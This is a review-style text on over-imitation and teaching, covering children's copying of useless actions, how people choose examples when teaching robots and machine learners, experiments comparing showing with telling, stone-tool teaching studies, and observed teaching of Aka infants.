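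Children are also selective about what they copy. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of 4- to 6-year-olds. The children tended to copy the majority, but not when the majority included the useless action. Both Hoehl and colleagues and *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* conclude that neither causal error nor social motives alone can explain over-imitation. The evidence supports this conclusion, because physical plausibility matters most when children are alone and focused on the result, while social motives matter most when someone is watching or has implied that there is a right way.

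### Adults and other primates

With Horner and Whiten's transparent box, overimitation increases with age. Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless actions, preschoolers copied many, and adults copied nearly all of them. This suggests that overimitation doesn't come from childish confusion, which people would be expected to outgrow.

Adults may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to copy. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a member of the research team posing as another visitor used both useful and useless actions to get a reward out of it. Nobody offered a demonstration or asked anyone to copy, but most of the children and most of the adults reproduced every useless action. This is the best evidence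 that overimitation is not just a product of laboratory games.

People copy fewer unnecessary actions with practice. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, children and adults performed 46% of a demonstrator's unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38% on their third, with no overall difference between the age groups.

Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans have so far not shown children's tendency to copy actions they can see are useless. *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* tested 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys with a two-action sequence. Whether the demonstrator communicated and how plausible the first action was both affected what each species copied. But comparisons with Bayesian models suggested that only the children may have understood the communication as teaching.

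### Different societies

Overimitation occurs in many societies, though at different rates and ages. Nielsen and colleagues found that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia copied useless actions about as often as preschoolers in Brisbane.

The main exception comes from the Central African Republic, where Berl and Hewlett (2015) found that children aged 4 to 7 from the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people, overimitated far less than children of the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm. Aka adults copied about as much as Western adults do. Reviewers disagree about how low the Aka children's rate was. Hoehl and colleagues write that they showed almost no overimitation, whereas *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* states that all the groups were more likely than not to perform the useless actions. One proposed explanation is that Aka society is more egalitarian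 and its adults put less pressure on children to conform, but a difference between two communities could have many other causes.

How a task is framed affects children's copying more in some places than in others. Clegg and Legare (2016) found that children in both Vanuatu and the United States copied closely when an adult presented the actions as a convention. When she presented them as a way to achieve a result, the American children copied less than those in Vanuatu.

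*Superimitação* (Pedroso and Zachi, 2025) combined 13 studies published between 2020 and 2022. Overimitation ranged from 16% to 81% across the samples. In one study, German children copied more than Namibian children, though both groups overimitated. In another, children copied less than adults in a Fijian community but more than adults in a Peruvian one.

Pedroso and Zachi conclude that overimitation does not change with age, but they cannot establish this by comparing average rates from studies that used different tasks, which could easily hide a trend. In one of their sources, the rate on a single task was 16% among 3-year-olds and 43% among 4-year-olds. The range of rates is more informative because it shows that no single figure describes how much children overimitate.

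### Learning from a poor teacher

A learner who assumes they are being taught can pick up useful steps without understanding them, as the beginner in the kitchen does with hand-washing. But the same assumption makes the learner copy the cook's pointless habits. Bonawitz and colleagues write that teaching limits what children consider "for better and for worse", which applies to unnecessary steps as much as to missing ones.

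The earlier calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a demonstrator tries sequences at random and happens to show three that include an extra action before BC. A learner who knows she is guessing should think there is a 50% chance that the extra action matters, while a learner who mistakes her for a teacher would be 98% sure that it does. More demonstrations of the same kind would increase this false confidence.

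Children can pass such errors on. Pedroso and Zachi describe a 2022 study by Stengelin and colleagues in which children who overimitated changed less when they taught the task to others, and spoke more in terms of rules. Prior experience can somewhat reduce this copying. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) found that 5-year-olds who had first explored a box on their own copied fewer useless steps than those who had first watched someone else. In a 2018 study by Schleihauf and colleagues, none of the children added useless actions after first seeing the efficient method. Some did after a second adult demonstrated those actions, but no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

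## Teaching a robot to classify objects: clear examples first

People teaching other people can use their own experience to guess what a learner will find clear. Their guesses are less reliable with a robot, which may learn very differently. Researchers who ask people to teach a machine know exactly how it learns, so they can compare the examples people choose with the ones that would work best.

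### Two examples or a curriculum

Objects can be lined up from the hardest to the easiest to pick up with one hand. If a learner knows the order but not where the graspable objects begin, a teacher can show the boundary with two examples, the last object that is not graspable and the first that is.

The teaching dimension, a measure from Goldman and Kearns (1995), is the smallest number of labelled examples that is enough to single out any concept in a given set. For a boundary on a line, it is 2, however many objects there are. A learner who instead asked about one object at a time would need up to five questions to find the boundary among 29 objects, even if each answer halved the remaining possibilities.

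A curriculum instead starts with easy examples and moves to hard ones. The teacher would begin at the two ends of the row, perhaps with a spoon and a sofa, and work inwards. McCandliss and colleagues (2002) used this order to teach Japanese listeners the difference between the English sounds r and l, and found that the listeners learned better when the training began with exaggerated versions of the sounds.

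### Which objects people show first

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested which advice people follow. Their 31 participants placed photos of everyday objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, and labelled each photo "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back. They then left the room, supposedly so that a humanlike robot could study the arrangement without seeing the labels. When they returned, they taught the robot by holding up one photo at a time and saying whether the object was graspable. They had 29 photos to choose from and were told to use as few as they felt necessary.

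Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. Nobody began near the boundary. Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Participants used about eight cards on average, four times the teaching dimension.

Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three types. In 14 of them, the teacher started with extreme objects and moved towards the boundary from both sides. In another 14, the teacher moved along the row from one end towards the other, and in the remaining 3, the teacher showed only graspable objects. They conclude that people follow the curriculum principle, but fewer than half of the participants clearly did. The sorting was also approximate, since it mostly depended on whether the first two cards had different labels. Zhu later counted the same sequences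 again and put three people in a different type.

The three people who showed only graspable objects were all among the 16 who could explain their examples freely, not the 15 who could only state the label. Khan and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.23.

The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants did not know this. The experiment therefore cannot show whether one order teaches better than another. Like the rectangle game, it had no doing condition, because people have no reason to hold up labelled cards for themselves.

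### Why clear examples might help

Khan and colleagues suggest that teachers start with clear examples because the robot may not know which feature matters. A squirrel is graspable, but it is also brown and furry. A learner who sees a squirrel labelled "graspable" and a piano labelled "not graspable" could conclude that "graspable" means furry.

In their model, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true boundary is at 1/2 on the relevant feature. The teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative example at b. Each possible rule places a threshold on a single feature, and the learner picks at random from all the rules that fit both examples.

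A rule about the relevant feature fits if its threshold θ is between b and a. It misclassifies a share |θ − 1/2| of all objects, and adding up these errors from b to a gives half of (1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)². A rule about an irrelevant feature fits if its threshold is between the two examples' values on that feature, and it is wrong half the time. If c is the sum of the differences between the examples on all the irrelevant features, these rules add c/2 to the total. Dividing the total by the combined length of all the intervals, a − b + c, gives the learner's expected error rate, or risk:

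Risk = ((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) ÷ (2 × (a − b + c))

If the examples do not differ on any irrelevant feature, c is 0. The risk then approaches 0 as the examples approach the boundary, while examples at the two extremes give a risk of 0.25. If c is 1, a pair at the boundary gives a risk of 0.5, no better than guessing, because almost every rule that fits the pair uses an irrelevant feature. A pair at the extremes gives a lower risk, 0.375, because many of the rules that fit it use the relevant feature, and even the poor ones are better than rules that use an irrelevant feature.

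The risk is lowest when the two examples are inside the extremes, at a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) ÷ 2 and b = 1 − a. When c is 1, these positions are about 0.87 and 0.13. If the teacher ignores the irrelevant features, two examples differ by an average of 1/3 on each of them, so c = 1 corresponds to three irrelevant features.

| Irrelevant features | Average c | Risk with a pair at the boundary | Risk with the extremes | Best positive example |
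|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approaches 0 | 0.25 | just above 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.94 |
| 99 | 33 | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.99 |

Under the model, a teacher should then move inwards because new examples have arbitrary values on the irrelevant features, so a rule about one of these features soon stops fitting. The probability that an irrelevant feature still separates the labels is 1/3 after two positive and two negative examples, and 1/10 after three of each. With nine irrelevant features and the average value of c, the formula places the best positive example at about 0.94 in the first pair, 0.82 in the second, 0.70 in the third and 0.61 in the fourth.

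However, starting with extremes helps least where the model's case for it is strongest. With 99 irrelevant features, extreme examples save the learner less than one error per hundred objects after the first pair. It seems unlikely that people choose clear examples because they sense such a small advantage. They may follow a general habit of starting with what is obvious, which works well enough with most learners. The model also does not explain why 14 people worked along the row from one end.

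### When only one feature varies

If people start with clear examples because objects have irrelevant features, they should start at the category boundary when objects have no irrelevant features. Khan and colleagues made this prediction in 2011. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports a test in which 32 people taught a category of lines that varied in only one way.

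| First examples and order | Graspable objects (31 people) | Lines (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at the boundary | 0% | 56% |
| From the extremes inwards | 48% | 19% |
| From one end to the other | 42% | 25% |
| Positive examples only | 10% | 0% |

This is good evidence for the theory because the prediction came first and the difference is large. But the boundary may also be easier to locate for lines. People can see which of two lines is longer, whereas it is debatable whether a cat is graspable.

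Zhu points out that a perfect teacher would need only two examples, even with many irrelevant features, if the two objects matched on all of those features, such as a small box and a large box of the same colour. Zhu rules this out by assuming that teachers attend only to the relevant feature, because people did not teach graspability this way. But people do teach this way in other tasks, as the near misses in Ouyang and Frank's study of text rules show. Teachers in that study also usually started with a positive example, doing so in 102 of 130 groups of related strings. They could invent their examples, whereas Khan and colleagues' participants had to use the photos they were given.

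### Teaching with and without guidance

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested whether short instructions, which they call teaching guidance, improve people's teaching. All four experiments took place online and used programs that actually learned. Participants could test the learner at any time.

In the first experiment, 160 people taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had a certain brow and a certain mouth, while up to 14 other features did not matter. The robot began with every possible combination of required features, about 43 million for faces with 16 features, and discarded those that contradicted an example. Four examples are enough to teach it:

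1. Show an angry face, which leaves 65,536 possibilities.
2. Change all 14 irrelevant features at once and show the result, which is still an angry face. This leaves 4 possibilities.
3. Change only the brow and show that the face is no longer angry, which leaves 2.
4. Restore the brow, change only the mouth and show that this face is not angry either, which leaves 1.

Half of the participants received these steps in plain language. The others received no guidance, but could win a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. Only 17 of the 80 unguided teachers gave enough information to single out the concept, and one of them did so with the minimum number of examples. Of the 80 guided teachers, 41 singled it out, and 17 of them used the minimum. The odds of singling out the concept were about 3.9 times as high with guidance.

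After the minimum number of examples, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly with guided teachers and 39% with unguided ones, a derived d of about 1.3. It answered "Not sure" for the other faces. It never made a mistake, because it classified a face only when all the remaining possibilities agreed.

In the second experiment, 40 new people received general advice instead of the steps. The advice was to make their angry faces as different from one another as possible, and to show other faces that were almost angry. They taught better than the unguided people in the first experiment, but not as well as those who had received the steps. Many did not know how many examples to give or when to stop.

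The third and fourth experiments tested similar advice with a different kind of learner, which labels each new item to match the most similar example it was given. In the third, 40 people chose from 50 photos to teach the learner to tell polar bears from other animals. Guidance made the learner more accurate after the first five examples (p = 0.046, a derived d of about 0.66), but learners in both groups ended with close to perfect accuracy. In the fourth, 40 people drew shapes with a mouse to teach the Greek letter alpha, and the guided group's learners were significantly more accurate at the end.

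Some people discovered these strategies by themselves. Across the experiments, 8 of the 120 unguided participants described the recommended approach in full when asked how they had taught, and another 25 described part of it.

### A robot that learns about houses

*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, shows more precisely where people go wrong. In the study, 24 people sat across a table from a robot called Simon and used coloured paper shapes to teach it what a "house" was. A house was any pink triangle above a square, whatever the sizes of the shapes or the colour of the square. Five examples would have been enough to teach this concept.

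Of the 24 people, 22 started with a positive example, but only 6 taught the concept completely, using an average of 10.7 examples. Only two people changed all the irrelevant features at once. Simon could still classify every object correctly after 14 of the 24 sessions, because it classified each object the way most of the remaining possible concepts would.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a virtual Simon one concept without guidance and then another with new instructions. Half were asked to use as few examples and questions as possible. Only 2 of these 10 taught the second concept completely, whereas 8 of all 20 had taught the first completely, and their examples were no more informative. Motivation alone was apparently not enough to improve their teaching, and they seem to have stopped too early.

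The other ten received the optimal strategy. The robot learned faster from them over the first five examples than from those who had only been asked to be efficient (a derived d of about 1.1). But only three taught the concept completely, and only one did so in five examples. Seven followed the advice about positive examples. The negative examples were harder, because people often kept changing the same feature instead of moving on to the next one.

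Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, solved this problem by having people give the first two examples and the learner then ask about the rest. A teacher knows which features are irrelevant and can change them all at once. If the learner tried this and the answer was "no", the answer would not show which change was responsible. But the learner can easily keep track of which features it has already asked about. All ten people who used this method taught the concept completely, with the minimum number of examples or close to it.

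### Bad teaching or teaching for a person?

These results could mean that people are poor teachers, or that they teach well for a learner that resembles a human. Cakmak and Thomaz consider the second explanation plausible. Many of their participants changed one feature at a time. Teaching this way, they would need 14 examples to do what the second step for the angry face does in one. But a person might find it hard to notice 14 changes at once, so the slower method may suit human learners.

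In the photo experiment, guided teachers often chose a particular panda as an animal that the learner might confuse with a polar bear. They knew that the learner compared only colours, and the panda was not a borderline case by colour. They seem to have used their own sense of which animals are alike.

The missing negative examples were the part of the strategy that people found hardest, but they matter less to a pragmatic learner. Suppose a teacher shows two houses that differ in everything except the pink triangle and the square. A cooperative human learner who assumes that the teacher chose them to inform will conclude that whatever stayed the same is essential, and will need no further examples. Simon was a literal learner, so it still had to treat the pink colour as a possible coincidence.

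There is also direct evidence that clear examples suit people. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, calculated the best training examples for a model of someone who can recall only a few examples when making a decision. The task was to sort lines into two categories by length. After training on lines far from the boundary, the model's error rate was 24.5%, compared with 39.7% after training on lines close to it. A model with unlimited recall had an error rate of 21.6% in both cases, the lowest possible because the correct labels were partly random. In an experiment with 600 people, learners did best with the examples chosen for the model with limited recall.

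This fits the way people taught graspability, but not the way most of Zhu's participants taught lines. Those participants started at the boundary, where examples would probably have confused a human learner with limited memory. They may have treated the task as a puzzle to solve with as few examples as possible, or expected a learner with perfect recall. Patil and colleagues presented the training lines in random order, so their result supports using clear examples, but not moving from clear to difficult ones.

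Machines also differ in which order of examples suits them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that some simple learning algorithms have much better guarantees on learning speed if examples far from the boundary come first. In one setting analysed in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), an easy-to-hard order made a neural network learn faster but only slightly improved its final performance. For Simon and the face-learning robot, the order did not affect what they could eventually conclude, so the only drawback of starting with obvious examples was the extra time.

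Treating the machine as a human-like learner explains only some of the shortcomings. People who forgot which features they had already changed, or who showed uninformative examples, would have wasted a human learner's time too. The most direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to have people teach the same concept to a person and to a machine, and to tell some of them how the machine learns. Cakmak and Thomaz mention a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people trained a recommendation system better after learning more about how it worked, which suggests that wrong beliefs about the learner are part of the problem.

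### Later studies

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people, nearly all without expertise in machine learning, to train an image recogniser on their phones in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*. Each person chose three similar products, such as spice jars, and took 30 photos of each. Varied photos help such a system, and 77 people varied at least one of distance, angle, background and lighting, but only 11 varied all four. Some of the others thought the photos should look as similar as possible.

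Almost everyone (98 people) photographed the label, which appeared on average in 85% of a person's photos. Hong and colleagues compare these photos to the extreme examples in the graspability study. The comparison is loose, because the recogniser learned from all the photos together and their order did not matter. But many participants assumed that the machine would read the text on the label, which is further evidence that people teach machines as if they were human.

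Participants could test their recogniser and then retrain it for a possible bonus, but their strategies hardly changed. The only significant difference was that fewer people varied the background. Many had tested the recogniser only with photos like those they had used for training, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), children tested image classifiers first with pictures similar to the training examples, then with unusual ones to try to confuse the system.

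How many examples a teacher may give also affects which ones they choose. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to pick imaginary creatures that would teach someone a species. The most popular choice was a typical creature when they could pick only one, and the two extremes when they could pick two.

Recent research on the order of examples mostly uses simulated teachers. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (2025) compares several orders for teaching an artificial agent, but these orders are not meant to resemble how people teach. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes work by Torpey and colleagues in which the order of images affected how well a system learned to outline objects. Starting with the images the system was least certain about did not consistently work better than a random order.

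Current language models have mainly acted as teachers in this research. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), models saw the route a learner had taken through a network and had to reveal one connection that would help the learner find a better route. Most models did well, and their choices best matched those of a teacher that infers what the learner does not know. The models also followed prompts to think about the learner's knowledge or about the rewards, but this did not reliably improve their teaching. By contrast, the people who taught cartoon faces improved considerably with a few lines of guidance. That guidance spelled out which examples to show, which may explain much of the difference.

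## Telling instead of showing

The demonstrators on the grids and at the piano could not tell their learners anything, but people who teach in everyday life usually can. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) give the example of teaching a friend how a rook moves in chess. You could drag the piece along a row and then a column, or state the rule. In two experiments, they assigned some teachers to show and others to tell, then compared what the learners understood.

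### Simple and complex rules

Both experiments used the same game, which pairs of people played online. The screen held 20 objects, five in each corner. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each of the eight kinds was worth 1 point or −1. The learner saw the objects but not their values, and had 8 seconds to collect objects. The teacher saw the values and watched the learner play. Teachers in the language group then typed messages to the learner, while those in the demonstration group played the same round themselves as the learner watched. Learners could not reply. After ten rounds, they had to say what each kind of object was worth.

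The rule behind the values varied in complexity, measured roughly by the number of features its shortest statement has to mention. "Pink objects are good" mentions one feature, and "solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good" mentions four. The most complex rules needed six, for example "blue objects are good unless they are solid squares, and solid pink triangles are also good".

In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, learners gave more correct answers when their teachers used language, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. The reported regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. These figures are approximate because the regression fits a straight line through all three levels. It also seems to treat a learner's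 eight answers as independent, although someone who has understood the rule will get all of them right. If the true standard errors were twice as large as reported, the overall advantage of language would still be clear, but its growth with complexity would be only marginally significant.

Sumers and colleagues' explanation is that language can convey the rule itself, while a demonstration conveys instances from which the learner has to infer it. With eight kinds of object, each either good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The sentence about solid pink and hollow blue objects identifies one of them. A demonstrator who collects or avoids five objects reveals the value of at most five kinds, which leaves at least 2³ = 8 possible rules, even if the learner notices and remembers everything.

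A second demonstration could show which of the remaining kinds of object were good, so ten rounds could easily have provided enough information. Learners probably struggled to remember the objects and work out what the good ones had in common. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good. Learners did infer simpler rules after demonstrations than after messages, by about half a feature on average, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have simplified the hardest rules on purpose to help their partner score.

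### When the teacher can't see what the learner sees

If language works by naming features, it should fail when the teacher can't see them. In the second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, half of the teachers saw only where the good and bad objects were, not their colour, shape or fill. This experiment used only simple and intermediate rules.

Hiding the features severely impaired teaching by language but left teaching by demonstration largely unaffected. It cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter for language, relative to its effect on demonstration. This result would remain clear even if the standard errors were twice as large. Learners in every group mostly worked out the simplest rules in the end. Even on those rules, pairs whose teachers used language without seeing the features scored lower along the way than pairs who used demonstrations.

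These teachers referred to particular objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Language can therefore describe individual objects too, but this takes a lot of effort. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round. Demonstrators avoid this effort because collecting a pink object shows that it is good, whether or not they know it is pink.

Participants' ratings of difficulty fit this account. With intermediate rules, demonstrators found the game easy but their learners found it hard. Teachers who used language and their learners both found it easy if the teacher could see the features, and hard if not.

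*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with a similar game, in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle gained or a square lost. The data come from 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

| Who played | Teacher or player could see | Average final score |
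|---|---|---|
| Learner taught by chat | Values, colours and shapes | 100 |
| Learner taught by chat | Values only | 59 |
| Learner taught by demonstration | Values, colours and shapes | 98 |
| Learner taught by demonstration | Values only | 105 |
| Person playing alone | Values only | 168 |
| Person playing alone | Colours and shapes only | 59 |

Learners whose chat teachers could not see colours and shapes did no better than people with no teacher. The derived d between the two chat groups is about 0.9. When both methods worked, learners taught by demonstration learned that circles in general were good but missed how much the colour mattered. Chat helped learners identify the best coloured circle, because teachers usually mentioned it first. Many of these teachers pointed out only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

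### Do people demonstrate by simply doing well?

In the second 2023 experiment, 1,078 of the 1,430 demonstrations (75%) earned the highest possible score for the round. Sumers and colleagues conclude that most demonstrators taught by acting optimally. This appears to conflict with the results of the coloured-tile and jumper-board experiments, where people took detours and risks to inform an observer.

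People may often see a good performance as the best lesson. The 2020 experiment supports this, because most demonstrators played for the maximum score even though their own scores did not count and both partners knew it. They would have lost nothing by picking up a bad object to show that it was bad. Over the first nine rounds, the demonstrators' scores did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the values and played alone. The derived d is about 0.16, and a difference of more than 0.5 is unlikely. When demonstrators did score below the maximum, Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy behind it, such as collecting a single object to communicate its value.

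But the game also left little time for informative detours, because demonstrators could visit only one corner properly in eight seconds. The best route was already informative, since it usually meant picking up good objects and steering around bad ones next to them. Doing the task well and showing someone how to do it therefore mostly required the same moves, whereas demonstrators on the coloured tiles had to do something extra to inform the observer.

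The score is also a poor measure of showing. Judged by points alone, even the Show group on the coloured tiles would have seemed to be just doing the task. A demonstrator with a maximum score may still have chosen the order of the objects to help the learner, or kept unusually far from a bad object.

However, most demonstrators could have told the learner at least somewhat more than they did. In the second round, they overwhelmingly collected five good objects in one corner and then headed for the next best corner. Only four of the eight kinds were good under any of the rules, so a corner with only good objects can reveal at most four kinds, which leaves at least 16 of the 256 possible rules. A corner with both good and bad objects could have narrowed them to eight and let the learner see the demonstrator avoid something.

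The 2023 experiments had no control group of people who saw the values and played only for themselves. The solo players of 2020 come close, but the comparison with them used scores, not routes. We therefore can't tell from the 75% figure how much the demonstrators adjusted their behaviour for the learner. The figure does make it unlikely that people always sacrifice performance when they demonstrate. They seem to do so mainly when performing well would leave the learner uninformed, and perhaps only when they have time.

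### Passing on a concept in conversation

The language teachers in these games could see the objects' values, so they knew which ones were good. In everyday life, teachers usually have to learn a concept before they can pass it on. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, studied both steps. One member of each pair clicked on 50 pictures of imaginary creatures to find out which belonged to a species, then explained the species to the other in an online chat. Both had to pick out members of the species from 50 new creatures. The rules for membership ranged from a single feature to combinations of several.

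Students in Chopra and colleagues' experiment were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% credible interval 2.7 to 8.2), although they had never seen a labelled example. They also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, students classified 11.1 of the 50 creatures differently from their own teacher, compared with 13.5 for other teachers of the same concept.

Most of the relevant messages contained general statements, either with a quantifier ("some will have wings") or without one ("they have saber teeth"). Few teachers listed the creatures they had seen. When a student did much worse than the teacher, the teacher had often left out the obvious word. One teacher described wingless bugs as "like a worm" and never mentioned wings.

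Talking about a concept took 57 seconds less on average than learning it from the pictures, but teachers had to click on every picture, which may have taken longer than they needed. Nobody chose the 50 pictures to teach the concept, so this was also not a comparison of telling with showing. A good demonstrator could have picked a few informative creatures, like the points in the corners of a rectangle.

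### Teaching people to make stone tools

Colours, shapes and wings are easy to describe in words because they have common names, but much of what people teach is physical skill. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) describes the most extensive comparison for this kind of skill. In the experiment, 184 students learned to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint with a hammerstone, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. Each student had five minutes to learn, then made as many good flakes as possible from a new piece of flint. Most then taught the next person in a chain. Two trained experimenters taught the first learner in each chain.

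There were five conditions, each allowing everything the previous one did. The table shows the estimates for the first learner in a chain.

| Condition | What it added | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a strike produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Seeing the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation | Watching the tutor work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
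| Basic teaching | Tutor could slow down, turn for a better view or adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Gesture | Any gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech | Talking | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Comparing the imitation condition with basic teaching is close to comparing doing with showing. In the imitation condition, tutors had an audience, but their pay depended only on their own performance. In the teaching conditions, it also depended on how well their pupils did. The grid experiments had no comparison group like the imitation condition.

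The odds that a flake was usable were about 1.9 times as high with basic teaching as with imitation. This odds ratio is between those for watching Show routes on the coloured tiles (1.5) and the jumper board (2.5). But the total quality of the flakes was about the same in both conditions. Teachers could also adjust a learner's grip, which is more than demonstrating, so the improvement may not have come from clearer movements.

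Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence that speech improved on gesture when they considered all six measures together. They suggest that learners can't see the important details of a fast strike, and that terms like "platform angle" (the angle of the edge that the hammer hits) help them break the task into parts. However, there were only six chains per condition, the six measures came from the same flakes, and the experimenters who taught the first learners knew what the study was about.

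The benefits of teaching also didn't last, and by the fifth learner performance was similar in all conditions. Learners in the speech condition passed on some facts about the edge for several steps but quickly lost information about the angle. Morgan and colleagues attribute these losses to the short learning time and expect that practice between lessons would have preserved more.

Learners in the speech condition also watched their tutors, so the experiment shows what talking adds to a demonstration, not whether it can replace one. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) tested speech alone with the same skill. A skilled tutor taught 61 students for five minutes using gesture, speech or both, and another 10 had no instruction. On average, 27% of flakes were usable after gesture, 30% after gesture and speech, 19% after speech alone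 and 15% without instruction. Students taught by speech alone did not do significantly better than those without instruction, and they did worse than those taught by gesture on all four measures.

Cataldo and colleagues also report no significant benefit from adding speech to gesture, and note that Morgan's group found none on any single measure. But only 11 people received both kinds of instruction, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Their flake quality averaged 3.8, compared with 3.0 after gesture alone (a derived d of about 0.7). Cataldo and colleagues also review two older, equally small studies that found no clear advantage of speech for more advanced stone tools.

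Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech as ways of teaching 30 novices. They credit language with conveying specific ideas about the stone, such as which surface the hammer should strike. This is compatible with the results of the object game. Words seem to help with the parts of a skill that people can state as a rule, while the learner has to see or feel the rest.

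### Choosing whether to show or tell

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how people could teach, so the results don't show which method people prefer. Most of the evidence on that comes from children. *Teaching As a Natural Cognitive Ability* (Strauss, 2005) describes experiments in which children learned a board game and then taught it to a friend. Children aged three and a half taught mostly by demonstration, while those aged five and a half mostly explained the game and used demonstrations to support the explanation.

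In *The development of children's teaching varies by cultural input*, Ye, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern depends on schooling. They asked 146 children aged 3 to 7 to teach puppets who had made mistakes in a simple game where players had to put a red piece, not a black one, inside a square. The American children came from a preschool and a museum. The Chinese children came from two preschools in Beijing, one with traditional teaching and one with a Western-style approach that adapts more to individual children. The table lists how often children showed a puppet what to do and how often they told it, though many did both.

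| Children | Showed: younger | Showed: older | Told: younger | Told: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 92% | 37% | 66% |
| China, traditional preschool | 98% | 96% | 24% | 50% |
| China, Western-style preschool | 96% | 95% | 32% | 70% |

Telling became much more common with age in all three settings, but it did not replace showing. The shift from showing to telling that Strauss describes therefore depends partly on which method researchers count as the main one. It would also have been odd to teach this game without moving the piece.

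Children from the traditional preschool told less than the American children (p = 0.03). The difference between them and children from the Western-style preschool was about as large but only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Ye and colleagues attribute these differences to how the children's teachers taught. But they visited only one preschool of each kind in China, two years apart, so many other differences could be responsible.

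Older children may tell more because they understand better what a learner doesn't know. Children who were better at judging the puppets' knowledge from their mistakes also explained more, even after Ye and colleagues controlled for age and setting. But scores on a standard test of whether a child understands false beliefs did not predict how much the child explained. Older children are also better at putting a rule into words, which neither of the study's two tasks measured.

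There is less evidence about adults. Sumers and colleagues cite 1982 work by Ellis and Rogoff to support the view that older children and adults tend to teach with language. They also note that demonstration remains widespread in music, dance, cooking, sports and medical procedures, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. We would expect this if people showed what is hard to put into words, but nobody in these studies gave adults the same task and let them choose whether to tell or show.

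Demonstrators may also move differently when they can talk. Someone who can say "this colour is safe" has less reason to step back and forth on it. The few people who showed the robot only graspable objects were all free to explain, and this may be why, though it could be chance. The parents who demonstrated toys could also talk, but they still changed their movements for infants, who understand few words.

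## Teaching outside the laboratory, and what has been replicated

Researchers asked the parents to demonstrate toys, and they also asked the pianists, the stone-tool tutors and the people in the grid experiments to demonstrate. Observing daily life is one way to find out how often people teach unprompted, but it lacks the control that makes an experiment easy to interpret.

### Counting lessons in Aka camps

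Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, analysed 10.1 hours of video of ten infants aged 12 to 14 months. The infants were Aka, the people whose children copied useless actions less than their farming neighbours did. Each video shows one infant for about an hour, usually in or near the camp. Hewlett and Roulette defined teaching as a caregiver changing their behaviour to help the infant acquire a skill or knowledge. They did not count helping an infant play with a stick, because it was unclear what the infant would learn.

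| Kind of teaching | Instances per hour | Infants who received it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing attention to a skill or fact by pointing, eye contact or similar cues | 4.1 | 8 |
| Demonstrating a task | 3.0 | 7 |
| Negative feedback | 2.7 | 6 |
| Moving the infant's body | 1.7 | 8 |
| Giving the infant a task | 1.4 | 6 |
| Redirecting the infant, for example away from a fire | 1.3 | 5 |
| Positive feedback | 1.2 | 5 |
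| Handing over a tool and letting the infant try | 0.9 | 5 |
| Explaining in words | 0.6 | 4 |

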